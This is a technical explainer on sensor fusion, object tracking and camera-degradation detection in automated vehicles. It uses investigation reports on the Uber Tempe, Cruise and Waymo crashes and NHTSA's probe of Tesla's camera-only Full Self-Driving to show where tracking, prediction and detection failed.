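Data association matches new readings to existing tracks. The software usually starts by predicting each track's position at the time of the new readings, as a Kalman filter does. It then compares every reading with every predicted position and excludes pairs that are too far apart, a step called gating. Gating uses the same ratio as a plausibility check, the difference divided by its expected spread. Finally, the software picks the best combination of the remaining pairs. A reading that fits no track starts a new one. A track that receives no reading continues on prediction alone until the software deletes it after a set number of misses.

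Suppose two people walk along a pavement, one behind the other. The software predicts that they are now 10.0 m and 11.0 m past a lamp post, with an expected spread of 0.5 m, and it rejects any match where the reading differs from the prediction by more than three times that spread. Both people have sped up, and the new readings are 10.8 m and 12.2 m.

| | Reading at 10.8 m | Reading at 12.2 m |
|---|---|---|
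| Person behind, predicted at 10.0 m | 1.6 | 4.4 (excluded) |
| Person in front, predicted at 11.0 m | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A simple method matches the closest pair first. It wrongly assigns the reading at 10.8 m to the person in front and has no match left for the person behind, so the reading at 12.2 m starts a new track. The software then has three tracks for two people, and the track for the person actually in front has no history. A better method compares complete sets of matches and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared ratios. It chooses correctly here because the correct set scores 1.6² + 2.4² = 8.3 and the wrong one scores 0.4² + 4.4² = 19.5. It can still fail when people pass behind one another or when a sensor misses one of them for a few frames.

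A system with several types of sensor must also match readings across them. If it fails to match a radar reading with a lidar reading of the same person, the track built from lidar readings will not include the radar's measurements.

### Why a position is not enough

The software needs a track's history, its list of past positions, to work out how an object is moving. Suppose a lidar measures a pedestrian's position ten times a second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The speed computed from two consecutive readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.4 m/s, which is about as fast as people walk. The standard deviation falls to 0.14 m/s if the readings are a second apart. A system that has just discarded a pedestrian's history therefore cannot tell whether she is walking or standing still, even if it detects her in every reading.

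Radar directly measures an object's speed only along the beam. A pedestrian who crosses the road at right angles to the beam has almost no speed in that direction, so the measurement does little to help the system track her.

Forecasts also depend on classification, because an object's label suggests what it is likely to do. A car in a traffic lane will probably continue along the lane, while a person standing beside a crosswalk may step onto it. Prediction software often combines this expectation, sometimes called a goal, with the object's track history.

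Tracking software can store an object's motion history separately from its label. If an object has moved sideways at 1.4 m/s for the last two seconds, that measurement is valid whether the object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, so the software should keep it when the label changes. The software also doesn't need to settle on one label. It can forecast a path for each plausible label and slow the car if any likely path crosses the car's own. Uber's test cars instead stopped using an object's motion history to predict its path when its label changed.

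### The crash in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped it with a developmental automated driving system (ADS), and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

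The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical details, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the agency's conclusions.

The car carried a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no faults during the trip. It fused data from all three types of sensor to classify objects. The system prioritised some tracking methods over others, and more recent observations over older ones. The NTSB does not give the full ranking, but in the recorded data a lidar label replaced the radar's after 0.4 seconds, and every later label came from the lidar.

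The system used an object's label to assign it a goal, then combined the goal with the object's track history to forecast its path. If the label changed, the software stopped using that history. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still forecast their path from their speed, but only while it continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

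It never gave the woman that label. The table shows what it recorded instead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
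| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

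After nearly every change of label, the software forecast that the pedestrian would stay still. Whenever a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the software forecast that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist normally would, but she was walking across it. She was about 10 feet (3 m) from the median kerb when the system first detected her, and the width of the road implies that she then walked roughly 9 m at a brisk pace before the car hit her. A straight line through her past positions would have led into the Volvo's lane.

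### A second without braking

The software did not forecast a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when Uber's rules for emergencies applied. Uber had defined an emergency as one requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

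Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently for no reason. The pause was in effect a plausibility check to see whether the danger persisted. In this case, the car travelled about 19 m during the pause.

When the one-second period ended, the software braked hard only if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

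This rule mattered because the Volvo could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. According to the NTSB, police estimated that the car could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, it could have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 m, and it was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but even with a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have been going around 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

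### Why the NTSB put the operator first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer in a slow-moving car could see a colleague in dark clothing near the median from 637 feet away.

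The NTSB also listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

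Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage. In the recordings they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using a phone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

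Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, although both could respond to pedestrians. It did this because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17, mainly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which Volvo's pedestrian braking worked.

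The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of the software's known limitations, including the failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. The choice of probable cause therefore does not mean that the software worked adequately. The NTSB reasoned that anyone testing an unfinished system should expect it to fail, so safety depends on the backups, which in this case were a distracted operator and a braking system that Uber had turned off.

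### How far this was a fusion failure

Part of the crash fits the definition of a fusion failure, though the NTSB does not use the term. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software failed to match the two readings and treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed. We can't tell how useful the radar's speed estimate would have been, because she was walking roughly at right angles to the beam.

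The later loss of history is harder to classify. The system tracked her until the crash, and its estimates of her current position seem to have been good enough. But because of how it was designed to pass information from tracking to prediction, the prediction step stopped using her old positions whenever the system changed its label for her. This had the same effect as a bad match, because the software then predicted her path as though it had only just detected her.

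Other errors would have remained even with perfect fusion. The network never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, which is a recognition error. The lack of a goal for people crossing between crosswalks is a prediction flaw, and the one-second pause was a planning decision. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some tracking history but still predicted that she would travel along the lane, so a stable but wrong label might have led to the same result.

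Sensor fusion was one of several factors in the Tempe crash, and probably not the largest. The prediction rules, the braking rules and the lack of supervision also contributed, and Uber could have changed all three without changing how it combined its sensors.

### An articulated bus with a hidden front

The software in the Tempe crash discarded old information too readily, whereas a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, crashed because its software kept old information for too long.

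On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and that the rear section would follow it, and the car braked too late.

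Tracking systems normally continue a track for a short time when something blocks the view, because the hidden object, such as a cyclist behind a van, is still there. But the forecast of its motion quickly becomes less accurate. If a bus brakes at 1.5 m/s² from the moment its front disappears from view, a forecast that assumes constant speed will, after two seconds, place the front 3 m too far ahead and overestimate its speed by 3 m/s. The Cruise car had better evidence of the front section's motion, because the rear section attached to it was visibly slowing down.

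Cruise attributed the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move. It may also have been a fusion failure in the sense used here, if the software gave too much weight to an old estimate and too little to a current reading. The filing doesn't describe the software in enough detail to tell. The problem affected 300 vehicles and came from a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash.

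### A pickup towed backwards

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's steered wheels were at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo car was approaching from behind. The car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

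Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) gives incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion as the cause and does not mention a failure to detect it. Waymo did not publish the reason for the incorrect prediction. A likely reason is that the prediction software expects a vehicle to move roughly in the direction it is pointing. That assumption is sensible for nearly all traffic, but here it conflicted with the pickup's visible motion. If so, the Waymo car gave too little weight to the pickup's track history, which would have corrected the prediction.

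The two collisions were a common-cause failure across a fleet. The cars had separate sensors and computers, but they ran the same software and made the same mistake. Once the first car had failed, the second was almost certain to fail in the same situation. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### A pedestrian lost during a collision

Cruise's other recall of 2023 followed a much more serious crash. On 2 October, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, but she survived.

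Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The analysis is the most detailed account of the crash, but Cruise redacted much of it. Stanford CIS (2024), a page from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, also cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

According to Exponent, the Cruise car had first detected the woman 38 seconds earlier, and it tracked her correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her. Its tracking then became intermittent as she tumbled over the Nissan. It last labeled her correctly 0.3 seconds before it reached her. About 0.05 seconds after that, it began to brake because its software had detected something in the space ahead. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

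The software then used the most recent tracking data, which came from the lidar, to determine which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the car that the relevant lidar units could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. The car therefore pulled over into the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact with a person it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

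The car was already in that lane and should have had no reason to move. However, its map mislabeled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, described this as an error about the car's location. Exponent's text is more specific and places the mistake in the map.

The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping. It reached 7.7 mph before the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others, treated this as a malfunction, and stopped the car. The woman's feet and lower legs were in the left-hand camera's view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

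Unlike in the Tempe crash, the pedestrian's changing label did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The error was in the track's position. Of the crashes in this section, the dragging is the closest to a pure fusion failure, because one sensor had evidence of a person under the car while the software acted on a track that another sensor had barely been able to update. But the map error also contributed, and the redactions hide how the software weighed the camera against the lidar.

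Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car could have avoided all contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that, which is a long time for a computer. But if the car had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have had no time to react, because she landed 0.78 seconds before the impact.

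*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the published reports to examine the earlier warning signs. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while a pedestrian was entering and crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts for her and a Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that possibility. After the Nissan hit her a few feet away, the robotaxi behaved as if she no longer existed.

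More broadly, Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without human approval. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman by then. He also points out that investigators found no broken hardware or software fault in the usual sense. Everything ran as designed, but the design could not cope with the situation. Koopman relies on the same redacted report, so he cannot establish why the tracking failed.

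### What the fixes changed and what could have found the flaws earlier

Uber changed its software so that it retained an object's past positions when the object's label changed and could forecast that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In its final report, the NTSB still recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

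Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It forecast her path correctly and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes. The new version combined those changes with others, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

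Uber could have exposed the prediction flaw before the crash with an inexpensive test. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the fleet's cameras had recorded about 50,000 trips along this route. Engineers could have found people in the recordings who crossed between crosswalks and compared their actual paths with the software's predictions. Testing detection alone would have missed the problem. Uber also used motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers to train its operators on a closed course. It could have sent a dummy with a bicycle across the road in front of a car under software control, which would have tested how the software labelled objects, predicted their paths and applied its braking rules together.

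Two days after the bus crash, Cruise installed new software on all its cars and determined that the error would not recur, but it did not say what it had changed. Since a specific release had introduced the flaw, the natural test was to run that release and the previous one on the same recordings of articulated buses and look for forecasts that had become worse. Recordings of a bus braking with its front hidden may have been scarce, but engineers could have created the situation by deleting the front section from the sensor data halfway through a recording.

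Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, again without describing the change. A general test would have covered the pickup towed backwards at an angle, a case that a test team could not reasonably be expected to think of. The test would simulate vehicles moving in a different direction from the one they face, at many angles and speeds, and check whether the forecast follows the motion. It would also cover skidding cars and badly loaded trailers.

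After the dragging, Cruise changed the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that a car with the update would have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 systems. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, such a collision could happen as often as three or four times a year or as rarely as once in three years.

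The recall addressed only what the car did after a collision. NHTSA, the US regulator that receives these filings, was already investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall filing contains no claim that the update made the car better at tracking a person it had just hit, or stopped it from speeding up towards someone in its lane.

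Cruise found the scope of the problem by searching its driving data and running simulations for about three weeks. It could have done similar work before it removed the human drivers. Koopman recounts that some Cruise staff considered the sequence of events too far-fetched to plan for, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". But engineers could have run a useful test without including the Nissan. They could have placed a dummy low on the ground in front of the car, let the car touch it at low speed, and checked whether the car then stayed still. They could also have deleted the pedestrian's track just before a simulated impact, to see what the car did when its software could not establish where the impact had occurred.

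## Detecting when cameras can no longer see well enough

In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the sensors had mostly recorded what was ahead, but the software misused the data. In other cases, the data are too poor to use. A low sun can turn part of a camera image white, and fog or dust can hide a car 50 m away. Degradation detection is software that checks whether a sensor's data are still good enough to keep using the system. If it works, the car can slow down or hand control to the driver before it reaches something its sensors cannot detect.

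Detecting when a camera can no longer see well enough is a different task from detecting a broken one. A frozen camera repeats the same frame and a dead one sends nothing, so fault-diagnosis software can detect both without any information about the road. A camera pointed into the sun passes such tests because it delivers new frames on time and correctly records a very bright scene, but the image contains too little information about the road.

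### How such a detector can work

One approach is to measure contrast. Fog scatters light, so an object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

where β describes how dense the fog is. By convention, the limit of visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. Software can estimate β from how quickly lane markings fade with distance. If β is 0.03 per metre, a dark car disappears at about 100 m.

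Whether 100 m of visibility is enough depends on the car's speed and on whether the software or a driver has to react. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² travels 70 m while braking. If the software reacts in half a second, the car stops in 86 m, just within the limit. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs 117 m, which is too far. At 60 mph, the car would stop in 92 m with the same driver. A detector should therefore compare the visible distance with the stopping distance, since fog that is harmless at car park speeds can be dangerous at motorway speeds.

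Glare needs a different measure because it usually destroys only part of the image. Software can count the pixels that have reached their maximum value and check where they are. Their location matters because a white patch over the lane ahead can hide a truck, while one in the sky does little harm.

Engineers can also train a neural network on images labelled "fog", "glare" or "dust", and have it issue an alert when its score passes a threshold. Tesla seems to do something similar. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla about the training data and thresholds of two systems called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Tesla has not published how they work.

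A third approach is to monitor the perception network itself. If it normally detects cars at 150 m and now first detects them at 60 m, the camera's view is probably degraded. But this fails on a quiet road, where an empty list of objects could mean the road is clear or fog is hiding a car.

All of these methods rely on the same images as the software they are meant to protect, so one bad image can cause errors in both. Radar provides a more independent check. If it is tracking a car 80 m ahead and the camera's detector cannot find that car, the camera may be degraded. A car with only cameras cannot make this comparison.

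The threshold is also difficult to set because poor visibility is rare. Suppose a detector assesses each ten-second period of driving, and visibility is too poor in one of every 1,000 periods. The table shows how two hypothetical threshold settings would perform over 100,000 periods, or about 278 hours of driving.

| Setting | Poor periods detected, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
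|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict | 70 | 50 | 58% |

The sensitive setting gives a false alert about every 17 minutes, and many drivers would learn to ignore the alerts. The strict setting gives a false alert about every five and a half hours but misses 30 of the 100 dangerous periods. Alerting only if the poor view persists would remove some false alerts but would delay warnings.

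### How much warning a driver needs

NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes from when fog or glare first comes into view to when the system first detects it, from that detection to the alert, and from the alert to when the system switches off. A car travelling at 70 mph covers 31 m during each second of these intervals.

The next table assumes that a stationary car blocks the lane and the driver brakes at 7 m/s². An attentive driver may react in about 1.5 seconds. A driver who has been looking elsewhere must first work out what is happening, so the last column allows 3 seconds, though some drivers would take longer.

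| Warning before impact | Distance to the stationary car | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31 m | 70 mph | 70 mph |
| 2 s | 63 m | 62 mph | 70 mph |
| 3 s | 94 m | 40 mph | 70 mph |
| 4 s | 125 m | Stops in time | 52 mph |
| 5 s | 156 m | Stops in time | 23 mph |
| 6 s | 188 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A warning one second before impact is useless to both drivers unless they can steer around the obstacle. The attentive driver needs at least 3.7 seconds and the distracted one 5.2 seconds. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a car at 70 mph reaches an obstacle within 3.2 seconds of it becoming visible. The system therefore has to warn when the fog begins, because a warning that waits for an obstacle to appear will always come too late.

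Even an early warning may not be enough. In glare, a driver can lower the sun visor or move her head, and may then see better than the camera. In thick fog, she probably sees no better than the camera, so the car should also slow down by itself. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it must slow down or stop safely on its own.

According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver looking at her phone could miss a silent yellow message. The agency has asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on safety.

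### Tesla's argument for cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021 the company began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says that some Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk the chief executive, Elon Musk, out of the change because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

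The case that Musk and Tesla have made has three premises:

1. Radar that conflicts with the cameras makes the system's picture of the road worse. In messages that Electrek published in 2025, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise".
2. The software cannot reliably resolve the conflict. In a post in April 2021, Musk asked which sensor one should believe when radar and vision disagree, and argued for concentrating on vision because it was more precise. He repeated the argument in August 2025, adding that the ambiguity increases risk.
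3. Cameras are good enough by themselves. Among the public statements that NHTSA lists are Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

Musk concluded that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded to Electrek that adding a high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that such radars were already available, and reports that Musk did not respond to that point. Musk's argument therefore applies to the radar Tesla had, and it gets weaker as radars improve.

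### Does radar make the picture worse?

The first premise reflects a real problem with radar. If a simple radar can separate objects only when they are 4 degrees apart, its uncertainty at 100 m is 7 m wide, or nearly two lanes. Some radars also cannot measure height, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a stopped car. A car that treats every such echo as an obstacle will brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may hit it.

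Ignoring the echoes is also risky. The technology site Hackaday discussed this trade-off in 2018, after a Tesla that still had radar drove into a concrete barrier. It inferred that Tesla gave the cameras more weight at high speed because the radar produced so many false alarms. Tesla's manual at the time warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph.

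But noise alone does not make a sensor harmful, because well-designed fusion software gives noisy readings little weight. Musk's claim can still be true of a system that weights its sensors wrongly or matches radar echoes to the wrong objects. Tesla may have found that its cameras worked better alone than when fused with radar, but that would be reason to suspect the fusion software as well as the radar.

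False braking also continued after Tesla dropped radar. NHTSA investigated it in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and closed the case in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Complaints or reports covered about 25,900 cars, but the agency identified no collisions. It found that some of Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone.

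That phrase is too vague to establish that removing radar caused more false braking, and the agency also noted that complaints rose around the time of a recall and media coverage. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, which supports Tesla's case by suggesting that software can largely fix false braking without radar. NHTSA now wants to know whether Tesla's later efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made its system miss more real hazards.

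### Can software resolve the conflict?

The answer to Musk's question about which sensor to believe depends on the conditions. Suppose a radar reports a stationary object in the lane, and 1 in 20 such reports is a real car. The camera's detector finds nothing. In clear weather it misses only 1 real car in 1,000, so the chance that a car is there falls to about 1 in 19,000, and the software should ignore the radar. In dense fog the detector misses 9 cars in 10, so the chance is still about 1 in 22, which is a good reason to slow down.

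The software must detect fog to make this calculation. If its degradation detector fails, the software will rely on the camera when it should not. A camera-only car has the same problem, with one less source of evidence that its camera is unreliable. Adding radar does not guarantee that the software will use it well, because a network trained on both sensors can learn to depend too much on the camera.

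A car can also respond to a disagreement between sensors without deciding which one is right, as the revised 737 MAX software does. It could ease off the accelerator and alert the driver while it gathers more readings. This response is less suitable if the car's radar raises false alarms every few minutes.

### Are cameras enough?

People drive mainly by sight, so cameras can supply enough information in good conditions. In May 2026 the Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). This is evidence that a camera-only car can do well on standard tests, but it is little evidence of how FSD performs in fog or glare, which NHTSA was investigating at the time.

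Human drivers also crash in fog, and careful ones slow down. Cameras may therefore be enough for a system that recognises their limits in time, but such a system cannot do without a degradation detector. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing discards, but it cannot recover anything from a pixel that has reached its maximum. It can help in fog only while some contrast remains.

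Regulators asked about degraded cameras long before Tesla removed radar. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, hit the side of a truck trailer. The news site Teslarati reported Tesla's explanation that the cameras had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. NHTSA then asked how the system determined whether its sensor input was "compromised or degraded".

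### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 of FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covered FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards in such conditions. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which focuses more narrowly on whether the system detects that its view has deteriorated and warns the driver in time.

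The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a person. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The table above shows how little a driver can do with a warning that late at motorway speed, although NHTSA has not published the timings or speeds for these crashes.

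The agency also found additional crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency's wording does not make clear whether this was true of all nine crashes. Even so, this is the finding most relevant to radar, because a moving vehicle ahead is one of the easiest things for a radar to track. If the vehicle had stopped, a simple radar might have discarded it along with signs and bridges.

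FSD no longer combined cameras with radar, so these crashes were not fusion failures in the sense used here. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's detector failed to identify poor visibility and warn the driver. It has not found that driving with cameras alone is a defect.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis indicates that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, raises concerns about both the original detector and the updated one.

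There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Investigators can miss a crash if they lack either a record that FSD was on or evidence that visibility was poor. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. In a separate audit, described in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency is examining why Tesla reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

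### The document titled "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-item request. One item concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. NHTSA asks for the related emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

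Electrek argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. The title and NHTSA's description make that a reasonable guess, but the contents are not public. The document could describe a few incidents or a systematic test, and it might concern a radar that Tesla considered adding later.

Other items may be more informative. NHTSA asks for the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests any tests in poor visibility from before or after the move to cameras alone, and any comparisons between versions or configurations of the system. For the detector, it wants counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses, which would show what threshold Tesla chose and how often the detector errs at that threshold.

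Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the company asked for six more weeks on eight items, including those on the "Radar Saves Us" document and on tests related to removing radar. The agency agreed, making them due on 23 September. As far as is publicly known, the investigation was still open in early December 2026, with no recall and no public answer about the document.

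The public may never see Tesla's full answers to NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (December 2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

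### What only a comparison can show

We cannot tell from these nine crashes whether radar would have made the cars safer. Nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in fog, glare or dust, so we cannot calculate a crash rate for those conditions. All nine crashes also involved cars without working radar fusion, so we have no crashes of cars with it to compare them with.

Nine crashes is a small number, even with a comparison group. Suppose cars with radar had driven the same distance in the same conditions and had five crashes instead of nine. If radar made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. If radar halved the crash rate, researchers would need about 70 crashes across both groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

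Nobody appears to have published a comparison of crash rates in poor visibility between Teslas with and without radar. The false-braking investigation came closest, but it concerned a different problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) compared the 2021 and 2022 cars with those from 2023 and 2024, although the agency could have chosen older cars that used radar. Klender reported for Teslarati that NHTSA had asked during an earlier investigation of Autopilot how many cars were vision-only, a figure needed to compare crash rates with and without radar.

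Comparing cars with and without radar would be hard now. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that Tesla turned off the radar even in older cars that had it, so a car with radar did not necessarily use it. Comparing cars from before and after 2021 would also mix the effect of radar with years of other software changes. The July 2026 request covers monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but only since July 2024 and without separating the miles by weather or sensors.

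A replay test would avoid most of these problems. Engineers would drive cars with cameras and radar through fog, dust and low sun, then run the same recordings through the software with and without the radar data. They could measure how far away each version detected the vehicle ahead, how often it would have braked unnecessarily, and how early it recognised that the camera was degraded. Each version would have to be trained for the sensors it used, because deleting the radar input from a network trained with it would make cameras alone look worse than they are.

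## How training data and training methods leave perception networks unprepared

Training can leave a perception network unprepared for many conditions besides a missing radar. The data may omit a situation, the labels may be wrong, or the list of classes may not cover an object on the road. A network can also learn to rely on a cue that only coincidentally accompanies the right answer in the training data.

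### Situations missing from the data

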